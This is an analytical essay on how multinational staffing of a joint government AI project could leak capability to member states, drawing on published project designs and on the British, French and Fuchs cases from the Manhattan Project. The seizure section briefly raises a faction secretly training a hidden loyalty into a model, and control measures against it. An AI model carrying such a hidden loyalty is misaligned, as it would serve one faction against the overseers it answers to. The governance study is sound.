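# Multinational staffing of a joint AI project and the leakage of capability to member states

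## Joint AI projects, mixed staffing and the two risks

A joint project is a programme to build advanced AI that several governments, its member states, sponsor and oversee together. A national programme builds the same technology under one government. Researchers have published designs for joint projects since at least 2023, partly because they fear that a single government with very capable AI could dominate all the others, and partly because they fear that rivals in a race would cut corners on safety.

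Mixed staffing means filling a project's technical, security and management posts with nationals of several member states. Some would be permanent employees, and others would be secondees, lent by a home government or employer that expects them back. Mixed staffing makes it harder for one government to take over the project, because staff from the other member states can see what is happening inside it. It also gives every member state citizens who know how the technology works and may later return home.

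### Four designs

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a single, highly secure facility with a monopoly on advanced AI, under a treaty that would ban large training runs everywhere else. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) described a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out the largest training runs together, beginning with a pilot. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (William MacAskill, Forethought, 2026) proposed a project modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which governments jointly ran communications satellites. Nine countries, including the United States, would found the project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which MacAskill defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful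 tasks more cheaply than people can. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposed a partnership, without the United States or China, of "bridge powers", countries that have their own researchers, data and computing centres but not enough of them to keep up alone with frontier AI, the most capable models of the day.

MacAskill defines such a project as one that several governments sponsor and "meaningfully" oversee. A partnership in which allies pay and one government decides would meet the sponsorship condition but might not meet the oversight condition. Belfield thinks a joint project is likely to take a form close to this. He expects the US government to be the primary decision-maker, while the others are notified or consulted and keep the right to leave. In a project like that, staff on the inside might be the other governments'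 best source of information.

The designs also differ on who would fill the posts. Hausenloy and colleagues want a multinational team of leading experts, but they concede that inclusion "may pose a direct tradeoff with security" and suggest that many countries could join the ban on outside development while few take part in the most advanced research. Belfield would put the computing clusters in the United States and leave physical, cyber and personnel security to the American national security community, so at least the security posts would not be mixed. In the Forethought note, MacAskill would contract the work to one or more AI companies, which would presumably do much of the hiring. Abecassis and colleagues would recruit researchers through national ties and gather them at a few core facilities, fewer than the number of member states. By their count, 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning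 researchers come from or now work in countries other than the United States and China.

Foreign researchers also give other governments bargaining power with the United States. MacAskill lists access to these researchers among the reasons the United States might join, since they could grow nervous about helping to build AGI that would leave one country wholly dominant. He also lists a ban on citizens working for American projects among the threats the other governments could make.

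### What governments have founded so far

As of early December 2026, no group of governments appears to have founded a joint project at the frontier of AI. The closest is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. The French presidency's *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026) describes a planned non-profit research laboratory with more than one billion euros in its first phase. Private partners, including the chip maker AMD, have committed 800 million euros over five years, and the participating countries plan to offer 100 million graphics-processor hours a year from public computing centres.

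Over a year, those hours equal about 11,400 processors running day and night. Jupiter, a German public supercomputer, has 24,000, according to Abecassis and colleagues. They also project that a single leading training run will cost about 1.1 billion dollars in 2026. EFAI's whole first phase is therefore worth roughly as much as one such run, and not all of that is cash.

EFAI is also still mostly a plan. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that the founders have not yet chosen a director or set up either the public consortium that will pool computing time or the laboratory it will own, and that they expect operations to begin in the second quarter of 2027. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* also describes both bodies as in preparation. The laboratory is meant to work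 on models of the physical world, new learning methods and tools for science, and its founders say they are committed to open science. If it publishes everything it finds, it will have little left to leak, but it is uncertain whether it will be that open because the founders have not settled the licences for its results, models or model parameters.

Other governments have taken smaller steps. BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* reports that Canada has joined Europe's shared supercomputing network. This gives Canadian researchers access to computing time but gives Canada no share in building a frontier model. Canada and Britain are "exploring staff exchanges" under a renewed partnership on AI security, according to the government statement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026). The people exchanged would be ordinary secondees,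 but the partnership covers testing and securing AI, not building it. Canada's AI minister has called for like-minded countries to go further and form coalitions that build AI as well as govern it, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026).

### Seizure and leakage

Seizure is an attempt by one government, or by a group inside the project, to take exclusive control of the project and its AI systems. MacAskill's example in the Forethought note is the United States taking full control of the data centres once the project has created AGI. He proposes to guard against this with voting rules, split custody of the model and remote shut-offs. His draft treaty also calls for constraints against an AI that is loyal to any single country or person. A faction that trained such a loyalty into the model might control the project without using soldiers or moving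 any hardware.

Leakage is any movement of the project's knowledge or models to a national programme, whether the project permits it, tolerates it or treats it as a crime. The term covers both a spy who takes a copied disk and a researcher who returns to her home university with better judgement than she had when she left. Leakage is not necessarily harmful. Abecassis and colleagues count stronger domestic AI industries among the benefits of their partnership, so some leakage to member states is part of what they intend.

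Much of the knowledge that protects a joint project against seizure is also the knowledge that leaks to member states. Suppose that one government's staff use the shared computers to train a model in secret. Belfield argues that a joint project would make this harder to hide than a national one would, because members would have to tell each other when a training run will take place, how long it will last, how much compute (computing power) it will use and which datasets go into it. A foreign engineer who has those details can notice a run that is not on the schedule, but they are also a fair part of what the engineer's own government would need to train a similar model. Detecting a hidden loyalty in a model would require more knowledge, because the engineer would have to understand the training data and methods well enough to see what does not belong there. That understanding would also make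 the engineer valuable to a national programme.

Some jobs let foreign staff help prevent seizure without learning much about how to build the AI. For example, a guard who holds one of several keys to a data centre offers some protection against seizure and learns almost nothing about training. But the guard could not tell whether a training run was legitimate, so a project that gave foreigners only such jobs would have no foreign staff able to watch for subtler kinds of seizure.

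How much leakage matters also depends on what member states may do at home. Hausenloy and colleagues would forbid advanced development outside the facility, and MacAskill would have members stop their own frontier training unless the project approves it. A national programme would then either breach the treaty or prepare for its failure. Belfield would bring the remaining private and national projects into the partnership only at a late stage, so for some years a returning engineer could join one of them.

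### Routes out, and who is waiting at the end

Knowledge probably leaves a joint project most often when staff go home. A secondee may return at the end of a term, or an employee may take a post in a national laboratory, without breaking any rule. A project that recruits through national ties should expect a good deal of this, since a researcher who joined partly for the sake of a home country has a reason to return to it. Hausenloy and colleagues propose non-compete clauses to try to prevent such moves.

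Espionage means secretly passing on anything the project forbids people to share. A spy can do this without leaving the project and, by staying, can keep supplying new material for years.

A project's own rules may also allow some sharing. Belfield considers passing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to licensed companies or agencies in each participating country. He compares this to a central enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations, and he accepts that someone would have to monitor the licensees so that they do not copy the weights or retrain the model for dangerous uses. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that members could regularly share research findings. Hausenloy and colleagues are much more wary. Some of the safety research at their proposed facility would look for ways to get the same capability from smaller models, and they point out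 that outsiders could use such methods to make the largest models far more capable. They would therefore vet research before other scientists see it, including scientists from signatory countries.

Capability could leak by any of these routes to a member state, or to an outsider that reaches the project through a member's staff. The designs discuss outsiders more. Belfield describes the American fear that bringing in allies would make it easier for adversaries to spy on the project or sabotage it. In the Forethought note, MacAskill grants that more actors could make information security harder, and he argues for strong security on the grounds that non-member states might steal the weights.

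Leakage to a member state is in one respect harder to handle than leakage to an outsider. All the member states have a common interest in stopping outsiders, and each can vet its own people on behalf of the rest. That vetting does not protect the project from the home government itself, which is one of the project's owners and may have chosen the secondee, issued the security clearance and taken a seat on the governing board.

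### What a person can carry

The most obvious things to take are documents and files, such as reports, code, training data and model weights. A copy is as good as the original, and whoever copies the weights can run the model without knowing how it was made. But a national programme would learn rather little from the weights alone about how to make the next model, and files have to be sent over a network or carried out of the building, both of which the project can at least try to monitor.

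Knowledge of which approaches fail is far easier for staff to take with them. It is seldom published, and Abecassis and colleagues note that frontier developers rely more on trade secrets than on patents, so a rival cannot look it up in public filings either. They also observe that staying at the frontier takes several training runs, many experiments and quick recovery from failed approaches in each generation of models, and they project that a single leading run will cost 2.8 billion dollars in 2027. An engineer who remembers that a certain design stops improving at large scale could save a national programme some of that money just by saying so.

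Rivals hardly need project staff to tell them that a capability is achievable. They can learn this as soon as the project announces a result or lets customers use a model, and they then know that money spent on the same goal will probably not be wasted. A purely national programme would reveal this too, so it has little bearing on staffing.

That leaves tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people gain by doing the work and cannot fully write down. *The TEA Set* (1974), by the sociologist Harry Collins, is the classic demonstration. It studied laboratories in Britain and North America that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in 1970, and journals had published the design. Yet Collins found nobody who had built a working one from written sources alone, although several groups had tried. The groups that succeeded had been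 in personal contact with people who already had one working. Some of what the newcomers needed was knowledge that the experienced builders did not realise they had, so they could not have published it. Secrecy also played a part, since some scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing more.

Collins's finding concerns laboratory lasers, which are very different from frontier AI models, and much of an AI engineer's work ends up as code that another engineer can read and run. The finding may therefore apply only in part. To the extent that it does, stolen files are less useful to a national programme than they seem, and a returning colleague is more useful. The colleague can also go home lawfully, and a project's security officers have less power to prevent this than any other route by which capability leaks.

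## What British and French scientists took home from the wartime bomb project

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, took in foreign scientists whose own governments also wanted the technology. After the war, British and French staff went home, where the British worked on a bomb and the French on a reactor. They left openly when their wartime posts ended, much as secondees to a joint AI project would. Other countries later built bombs without returning staff, so we can ask how much difference the returning scientists made.

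### How Britain got into an American project

Britain took the idea of an atomic bomb seriously before the United States did. In the spring of 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at Birmingham University, predicted that a fairly small mass of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, would sustain an explosive chain reaction. A committee of British scientists code-named MAUD tested the idea and concluded in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible. President Roosevelt then proposed a joint project. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, the British showed no enthusiasm, partly because they felt they were ahead in the science.

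A year later they had lost that lead. The US Army had taken over the American work and imposed strict security. Fakley writes in *The British Mission* that the only real exchange left was about one method of enriching uranium and the use of heavy water in reactors. Fakley was a senior nuclear adviser at the British defence ministry, and his article draws on Margaret Gowing's official history. Britain studied a programme of its own and found that it could not finish in time to affect the war in Europe. Britain spent about half a million pounds in 1943, when the Americans already expected their project to cost more than a billion dollars.

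The British and American governments also distrusted each other's commercial motives. Turchetti (2020), in *The (Science Diplomacy) Origins of the Cold War*, describes a long quarrel over patents and postwar profits from atomic energy. The quarrel eased after the British replaced Wallace Akers, an administrator from the chemical company ICI. American firms that hoped to profit from atomic energy themselves welcomed his departure.

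Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. Each country promised not to use the bomb against the other, and not to use it against anyone else or disclose it to a third country without the other's consent. Britain agreed that the United States could limit any commercial advantage Britain gained from the project after the war. A Combined Policy Committee would oversee the collaboration. Britain could veto the use of the bomb in principle, but the Americans paid for the project and ran it. Belfield expects a joint AI project to work in much the same way.

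### Posts at Los Alamos

Fakley lists nineteen British-sponsored scientists and two consultants at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. The consultants were the Danish physicist Niels Bohr and Geoffrey Taylor, a British expert on fluid motion. Several of the scientists were refugees from Nazi persecution. All nineteen joined existing groups and did not form a British unit. Six came to lead joint groups: Frisch, Peierls, Egon Bretscher, P. B. Moon, George Placzek and William Penney. A seventh, W. G. Marley, led a section.

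According to the historian Ferenc Szasz, cited in Piccolo's *Los Alamos and the British Mission* (2023), Frisch's group worked on critical assemblies, Bretscher's did experiments towards a hydrogen bomb, and Placzek's worked on composite weapons. A critical assembly contains just enough material to sustain a chain reaction. The laboratory's technical staff had grown to around 3,000 by 1945, according to *Knowing Machines*, a book of essays by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1996). The British were therefore less than one per cent of the staff, but they held several posts that let them see well beyond their own work.

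Most of those who arrived later worked on implosion, in which a shell of explosives squeezes a plutonium core until it detonates. The Americans learned from them too. James Tuck suggested the explosive lenses, shaped charges that focus the blast evenly on the core. Taylor supplied much of the physical intuition that the American theorists lacked. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, often praised the British contribution but added that the United States could have managed without it.

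The Americans did keep all British scientists out of one area, the preparation of plutonium and the study of its chemistry and metallurgy, which covered purifying, melting and shaping the metal. This applied whatever their rank, so even a British group leader could know a great deal about implosion and very little about how to make the plutonium core that the explosives would compress. British involvement in uranium enrichment varied. About 35 British scientists joined a team at Berkeley that enriched uranium using magnets, and most stayed until the end of the war as full members of the American group. Others worked on enrichment by gaseous diffusion, but all of them had left by the autumn of 1944.

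### The Americans stop sharing

Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1944 that full collaboration would continue after the war. Roosevelt never told any member of his government, and Brown calls the agreement a dead letter. In August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, also known as the McMahon Act, which made passing on restricted data punishable by death. Restricted data included civilian as well as military information.

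The first draft of McMahon's bill had allowed for some international exchange. While Congress was considering the bill, news broke of a Soviet spy network in Canada. The later exposure of Alan Nunn May, a British physicist at the project's Montreal laboratory, deepened the mistrust. Supporters of secrecy gained influence, and a section titled "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information". Piccolo writes that British scientists at Los Alamos lost access even to their own reports. The last of them, Ernest Titterton, left on 12 April 1947.

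By passing a law, without force or a secret operation, the United States had thus taken sole control of what it had developed with Britain. The British group leaders at Los Alamos could not prevent this, but they could help Britain start again. In January 1947 a secret meeting of ministers decided to build a British bomb. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, told them that Britain "could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly". British officials had begun contingency plans for making plutonium in September 1945, almost a year before Truman signed the American law, so the law was not the only reason for the decision.

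A later understanding let Britain receive some technical information again for a time, on grounds of common defence, but officials in Washington kept arguing about how much to give. In February 1950, the exposure of Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team who had spied for the Soviet Union, ended any prospect of a joint programme. Britain and the United States did not exchange weapons information again until a 1958 agreement allowed it. Britain therefore had to rely on what its own people could work out or remember for almost all of its first bomb programme.

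### Rebuilding the bomb from memory

Penney led the weapons work. His team set out to copy the plutonium implosion bomb that the Americans had dropped on Nagasaki, because they wanted a design that had already worked. MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi give the fullest account of how this went in a chapter that cites books by Gowing and Szasz.

Under their agreement with the Americans, the British had left their written records at Los Alamos. The former staff helped compile "a working manual" from memory, hoping it would let Britain duplicate the bomb without repeating the laboratory's work. Fuchs was especially useful. His memory of the project was outstanding because he had been reporting on it to the Soviet Union, and unlike his colleagues, he had taken papers out with him. The British programme is therefore imperfect evidence of how much honest staff can take home in memory alone.

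The returning scientists could list the bomb's components and explain how it worked, but their practical knowledge had gaps. They knew a few convenient tricks for handling plutonium but not much else about its metallurgy. None of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not attack. They had to work out the chemistry, manufacture and handling of polonium, which went into the device that starts the chain reaction. They also had to repeat experiments whose numerical results were in the files they had left behind.

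The gap in plutonium metallurgy is to be expected, given the American restriction. But the British also struggled with parts of the bomb that they had worked on themselves. Tuck had suggested the explosive lenses, and the British team felt confident about designing them. Yet they never found a way to stop the lenses from shrinking unevenly in their casts, and eventually filled the gaps with adhesive tape. They also often had to invent techniques for the circuits that set off the explosives, which the production workers then had to practise. Someone who has proposed a component, or tested it in a laboratory, does not necessarily know how to manufacture it.

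The team's bomb ended up different from the Nagasaki bomb. The Americans had assembled theirs on the ground, but the British thought it unsafe for a bomber to take off with a complete weapon, so they planned to finish the assembly in flight. They then began to worry that a chain reaction might start by accident during this work. In September 1950, Penney reluctantly changed the design of the bomb's centre. The manual's design had guided the programme for the three years and eight months since the decision to build a bomb, and the team needed another two years to develop and build something different. They changed the centre again in mid-1951. Firing trials finally reassured them in the summer of 1952 that the imperfect lenses would not ruin the explosion, and they tested the bomb that October.

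The planners had also badly underestimated the task. In November 1944, when British scientists were already working at Los Alamos, the first plans for a post-war British research establishment allowed for fewer than 400 staff for both reactors and weapons. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons. The Americans had made the same mistake earlier. In May 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, thought that three experienced theorists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb's design.

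Missing knowledge slowed the British, but so did other parts of the state, which had different priorities and were reluctant to release skilled people. Britain also had less money and equipment for producing plutonium. Uranium seems to have been less of a problem, at least at first, since Brown reports that Britain was receiving half the ore the Congo shipped.

Accounts differ on how much the returning scientists brought home. Fakley thinks that Britain benefited considerably and that its post-war programme would have gone very differently without the wartime collaboration. As evidence of what the programme achieved, he notes that Britain and the United States had developed remarkably similar weapons technology when they compared their work in 1958, after eleven years of separation. The similarity could be due to their shared start at Los Alamos, or to physics and engineering leaving designers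 few good options. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, argues that the British, like the Soviets, had to invent most of the practical skill for themselves, although the British had Fuchs in person and the Soviets had only his documents.

### The French at Montreal

The French took home a different kind of knowledge because they worked at the Montreal Laboratory, a British and Canadian project that worked mainly on reactors. The Nuclear Museum names five prominent French scientists who contributed to the Manhattan Project: Lew Kowarski, Hans von Halban, Bertrand Goldschmidt, Pierre Auger and Jules Guéron. According to Turchetti, Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research, resented the British for bringing them in.

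Goldschmidt came closest to the American secrets. A chemist and former personal assistant to Marie Curie, he had left France after the Vichy government dismissed him from his university post under its anti-Jewish laws. In 1941 the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard tried to recruit him to their team at Columbia University, but Washington told them to hire no more foreigners. The Free French, who were continuing the war from exile, then offered his services to Britain. In the summer of 1942 the British embassy sent him to Chicago to learn about the chemistry of plutonium. He found Fermi and Szilard there, amused that he had got in after all. Goldschmidt tells the story in *Summer 1942 in Chicago*.

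The head of the Chicago group told Goldschmidt that he would have access to everything but asked him to limit himself voluntarily to chemistry. Secrecy was strict even among colleagues. At a meeting in August 1942, Glenn Seaborg, who had discovered plutonium, announced that his chemists had seen a compound of it for the first time, but said he was not allowed to tell his colleagues which one. Yet Goldschmidt spent almost four months in Seaborg's team, where about ten small groups shared one large room and tried different ways to separate plutonium from uranium, so he was well placed to see which methods worked.

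Goldschmidt took what he had learned in Chicago to Montreal, along with a few micrograms of plutonium. Another French scientist, Louis Rapkine, had arranged his placement in Chicago, according to Theatrum Belli's summary of a doctoral thesis by Delime (2022). Earlier writers had treated the placement as a lucky accident. At Montreal Goldschmidt developed his own process for extracting plutonium, the first workable one outside the American programme. Kowarski designed and led the construction of ZEEP, a small reactor at Chalk River in Ontario. On 5 September 1945 it became the first reactor to run outside the United States.

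Officially, the French could take very little of this home. The Quebec Agreement barred Britain and the United States from sharing anything about the project with a third country, including France, without each other's consent. The rule was hard to enforce on French citizens. *France acquired a bargaining power out of all proportion*, a post on the blog Isegoria, quotes Groves's memoirs on the problem. The French in Montreal kept in touch with former colleagues in Algiers, and through them with their old leader, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who was still in Paris. When Halban returned to London after speaking with Joliot-Curie, Groves's agents questioned him closely about what they had discussed.

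In 1946 several of the Montreal scientists returned to France and became the core of its new atomic energy commission, led by Joliot-Curie. France had much less technical information than Britain or the United States, and its industry was in disarray. But Kowarski thought France's chief advantage was "a handful of men with the right kind of experience", according to the report of his lecture in Nature's *Atomic Energy Developments, 1946-50* (1950).

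Kowarski's recollections in the American Institute of Physics' *Lew Kowarski* (1970) show most clearly how that experience was useful. The commission first wanted a reactor of a couple of hundred kilowatts, which needed uranium metal. Purifying the metal went badly. Kowarski knew something about purification from his last assignment in England, but the commission had put others in charge of it. In the summer of 1947 Goldschmidt proposed building something like ZEEP instead, which could run on uranium oxide because it produced hardly any heat. The commission agreed in late August, almost absent-mindedly in Kowarski's view, and put him in charge. The reactor, called ZOE, started fifteen and a half months later, on 15 December 1948.

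Kowarski says this was fairly easy, although outsiders thought it a miracle. He describes a reactor of this type as little more than a tank of heavy water with uranium in it, and says the proportions can be ten per cent off without much harm. In his opinion, the difficulty was that people who had never built one would not have known where to begin. Even after ZEEP, nobody on the team had physical data for a reactor of this kind with oxide fuel, so Kowarski gave his colleagues rough ranges he had worked out in a few minutes. One colleague, a military intelligence man, then produced exact figures. He was vague about the data behind them but took care to stay within Kowarski's ranges. Jacques Stohr, a French metallurgist with hardly any formal qualifications, made the dense oxide fuel in furnaces he designed and built himself.

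Kowarski had also kept some of his notes from Canada on reactor calculations, and he passed them to the intelligence man, whose group was supposed to study them. It is unclear whether Kowarski had permission to keep them. A few years later the same man told his subordinates that his task had been to extract American secrets from Kowarski bit by bit. A government may question a returning scientist for what he learned abroad, as well as employ him.

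By early 1950 the commission had equipped its uranium factory to extract plutonium as well. Goldschmidt worked for the commission and followed its chemistry closely, so the extraction method very likely drew on what he had learned in Chicago and Montreal, although it is hard to establish how much of it was his. Kowarski told his London audience that the plutonium was only for science. He pointed out that ZOE would have to run for many hundreds of years to make enough for one bomb.

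The French scientists who came home had less to offer when France decided to build a weapon. MacKenzie notes that those who had taken part in the Manhattan Project had worked on producing materials, not designing bombs. France set up two weapons research centres in 1955 and had more than 750 people on the project by 1957, not counting those who produced plutonium. That number tripled within two years, and France tested its first bomb in February 1960.

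### MacKenzie and Spinardi's comparison

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, compared these programmes with others to find out what a country needs besides written information. They reasoned that if diagrams and published physics were enough, a country with the right materials could build a basic bomb fairly easily. If the work also depended on tacit knowledge, each new country would have to develop that knowledge again, which might be as hard as the first time, and its copies might differ from the original. The dates below come from the reprint in MacKenzie's book, and the lengths are the differences between them.

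| Programme | Start | First bomb | Years | Close contact with earlier designers | Attempt to copy an earlier bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No evidence of one |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | No | No evidence of one |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | about 10 | Unclear | Unclear |
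| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 | Unclear | Unclear |

For South Africa, the later date is when it built its first weapon, because it has no known test. Every later programme took longer than the original, although its scientists knew from the start that a bomb was possible. The Soviet team had a detailed description of the American bomb from Fuchs, but its leader said it still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. American officials believed that China later gave Pakistan a complete bomb design, and that Pakistan then needed several years to master implosion. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that later programmes had at least some of the features of independent reinvention.

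The table reflects much more than knowledge. Every country in it had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium while designing the weapon, and nobody can say how long the design would have taken if the material had been ready. Stalin gave his programme enormous priority, while British officials competed with each other for engineers. China received a reactor and training for thousands of engineers from the Soviet Union, but it still had to build up much of the rest of its industry, an effort that involved several hundred thousand people. The Smyth Report, the official American account published in 1945, helped the Soviet team to pursue fewer methods at once, and later programmes could buy computers and textbooks that had not existed in the 1940s. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that these differences rule out any statement of the form "a bomb takes so many years".

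One American case avoids part of the problem, because the laboratory had access to both bomb material and documents. In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California. It could draw on the national stock of bomb material, and staff with clearance could read everything that Los Alamos had written. But few of them had designed a weapon before, and bad relations with Los Alamos made it difficult to work together in person. Livermore's first two tests failed, and the first explosion was so weak that it left the tower holding the device standing. The laboratory had no successful test until March 1955. However, Livermore had deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos and had tried a new material in both bombs, which weakens the case as evidence that documents are not enough.

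MacKenzie and Spinardi also acknowledge evidence against their argument. Other countries' first tests all seem to have succeeded, even where there were no experienced designers. They rely partly on interviews with American designers, many of whom opposed a test ban and so had a reason to stress how much their work depended on experience, though designers who favoured a ban did not deny this. The step from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb also seems to have depended less on tacit knowledge, since the Soviet Union, Britain and China all made it faster than the United States had.

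A more basic weakness of the table, as evidence about returning staff, is that it includes only one clear case of people taking weapons knowledge home, because Britain is the only country in it known to have had close contact with earlier designers.

### How much time the returners saved

Going by the dates alone, the returning scientists saved Britain no time. The Soviet Union worked from stolen documents, with no returning staff, and built a bomb in four years. France had no returning weapons designers and took five years, the same as Britain. But the Soviet Union put in far more effort, and France started in 1955 with almost a decade of reactor work behind it.

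The returning scientists' contribution may be better measured by the mistakes they helped Britain avoid. From the spring of 1943 until July 1944, Los Alamos planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another with a gun. It gave up when measurements showed that plutonium from a reactor would start its chain reaction too early and fizzle. Other work, including work on implosion, had continued in the meantime, so the laboratory did not lose all of those fifteen months, but it had to reorganise around a method it barely understood. Penney's team knew from the start that they needed implosion and had a fair idea of how its parts fitted together. They could not have learned this from the Smyth Report, which, as Dennis points out, contained little about the plutonium bomb.

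The returning scientists saved Britain perhaps one to two years, though the evidence would also fit a smaller saving. Any saving probably brought the test forward, because the team was solving last-minute problems with both the weapon and the plutonium supply in the programme's final year. Another year of design work would probably have delayed the test by a year. Much of what the scientists supplied could have come from documents, as it did in the Soviet Union, but Britain needed the people largely because its papers were in New Mexico.

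For France, the returning scientists' main contribution was probably the 1947 decision to build a simpler reactor. The commission had spent about seventeen months planning one that it could not fuel because it lacked uranium metal. Goldschmidt and Kowarski could propose the simpler design with confidence because Kowarski had already built something similar. Without them, France might have waited for the metal, and nobody knows for how long. Their early start did not lead quickly to a bomb, since the French government committed itself to one only in 1954. By then the commission was pushing Kowarski aside. It had formally begun to take away his responsibilities in 1952, partly, he thought, because he had not attended the École Polytechnique, the engineering school that trained much of the French technical elite.

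## Klaus Fuchs and spying by project staff

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, took knowledge from the Manhattan Project to both Britain and the Soviet Union. Nobody objected when he brought it back to Britain at the end of his post at Los Alamos, since his British colleagues were doing the same. He also passed it secretly to the Soviet Union, which was Britain and the United States' ally against Germany but had no part in the project. The Americans had relied on Britain's word about him and had never checked him themselves.

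### How Fuchs got his clearance

Fuchs joined the German Communist Party before the Nazis came to power, and fled to Britain in 1933. British officials soon heard that he was a communist, but gave the information little weight because it came from the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police. In 1940 Britain interned him along with most other German nationals and sent him to a camp in Canada, then released him.

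Rudolf Peierls wanted Klaus Fuchs for the bomb calculations at Birmingham. Officials hesitated and asked Peierls not to tell Fuchs what the work was for. Peierls answered that Fuchs would be useless unless he knew exactly what they were trying to do, and that there was "no half-way house", according to the recollections in Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs*. Fuchs started in May 1941. He did not yet have full clearance, according to Coldspur's *The Mysterious Affair at Peierls (Part 2)*, a post on an independent researcher's blog. Kassimeris and Price (2023) write in *'What did you do to them Klaus?'* that he eventually got it despite concerns inside MI5, the British security service, and that Peierls vouched for him.

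British security therefore had a correct report that Fuchs was a Communist, but from a source it distrusted. Clement Attlee, the prime minister, told Parliament in March 1950 that officials had looked into the allegation and found no support for it. The writer Rebecca West gave a different account, which the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy reprinted in *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951). She wrote that a wartime tribunal for enemy aliens had accepted his party membership as proof that he opposed the Nazis. If she was right, one part of the British government had already treated the allegation as true.

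Better information might not have kept Fuchs out. Kassimeris and Price found that Britain put winning the war first and cleared a significant number of scientists with communist beliefs whom it would have refused in peacetime. Peierls was in a good position to judge Fuchs, but he also badly needed him.

### Why the Americans did not check

The Quebec Agreement did not say how the partners should vet their staff. According to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the US Army received written assurances from Britain that Fuchs was loyal and did not ask what evidence supported them, because Britain was a sovereign nation. A summary in the FBI's file on Fuchs adds that the Army never asked the bureau to investigate anyone in the British Mission. Under a 1943 arrangement, the bureau stayed away from the bomb project unless the military asked for help.

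The committee offered some excuses. The Army had to hire tens of thousands of people quickly, and much of its security effort went into keeping the project secret from Germany and Japan. An American inquiry into Fuchs could not have gone very deep, since he had spent most of his life in an enemy country.

An inquiry might still have found cause for concern. Fuchs had a sister in Cambridge, Massachusetts, whose husband had belonged to the Communist Party there. By September 1949 the FBI also had Fuchs's name from a captured German list of communists and Soviet agents, and from a notebook belonging to Israel Halperin, a mathematician whom the Canadian police had arrested in their spy inquiry. None of this proved that Fuchs was a spy. But the FBI sent this information to the British only after American codebreakers had given both countries a reason to look for a spy. So for some time each partner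 had information about Fuchs that might have worried the other.

The Americans kept relying on British clearances after the war. Fuchs visited the United States in November 1947 as a British delegate to a conference about which wartime secrets the partners could release. The Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over from the Army, cleared him sixteen days after the date of the British request, and the FBI could find no record that anyone had asked it to check him. Three days after Fuchs's arrest in 1950, the commission's general manager confirmed that it still accepted the clearances Britain and Canada gave their own staff, "just as they accept ours".

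A joint AI project would have a similar weakness if each member state vetted its own secondees. MacAskill's design has nine founding countries, so it would then depend on nine vetting systems, and a spy would need to get past only one. The other members would find it hard to demand the evidence behind a clearance, because doing so would imply that they distrusted a partner.

### What he passed, and when

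Fuchs seems to have given more than he first intended. In his confession, extracted in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he wrote that he had planned only to tell the Soviets that the bomb project existed. A Soviet document quoted by Spartacus Educational dates his recruitment to August 1941, while MI5's *Klaus Fuchs* puts his approach to the Soviets late that year. In Britain he met his contacts every two or three months. At first he gave them only papers he had written himself, but soon he gave them everything he had.

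In December 1943 Fuchs moved to New York to work on gaseous diffusion, the method of enriching uranium to be used in a huge plant the Americans were building at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. He had to calculate how disturbances in the gas flow would affect the plant's output. To do this he needed the number and size of its stages, their temperatures and pressures, and the amount and purity of uranium-235 that the designers expected. Karl Cohen, who had directed a theoretical group on the project, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that Fuchs understood the theory so well that he could have reconstructed the whole programme from scattered pieces.

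Cohen also explained why compartmentalisation, which limits people to the information their own tasks require, had not restricted what Fuchs knew. The Americans kept the plutonium, enrichment and weapons projects apart, but British theoretical physicists worked on all three. By the end of 1943, Fuchs therefore probably knew as much about the whole project as its most senior American members.

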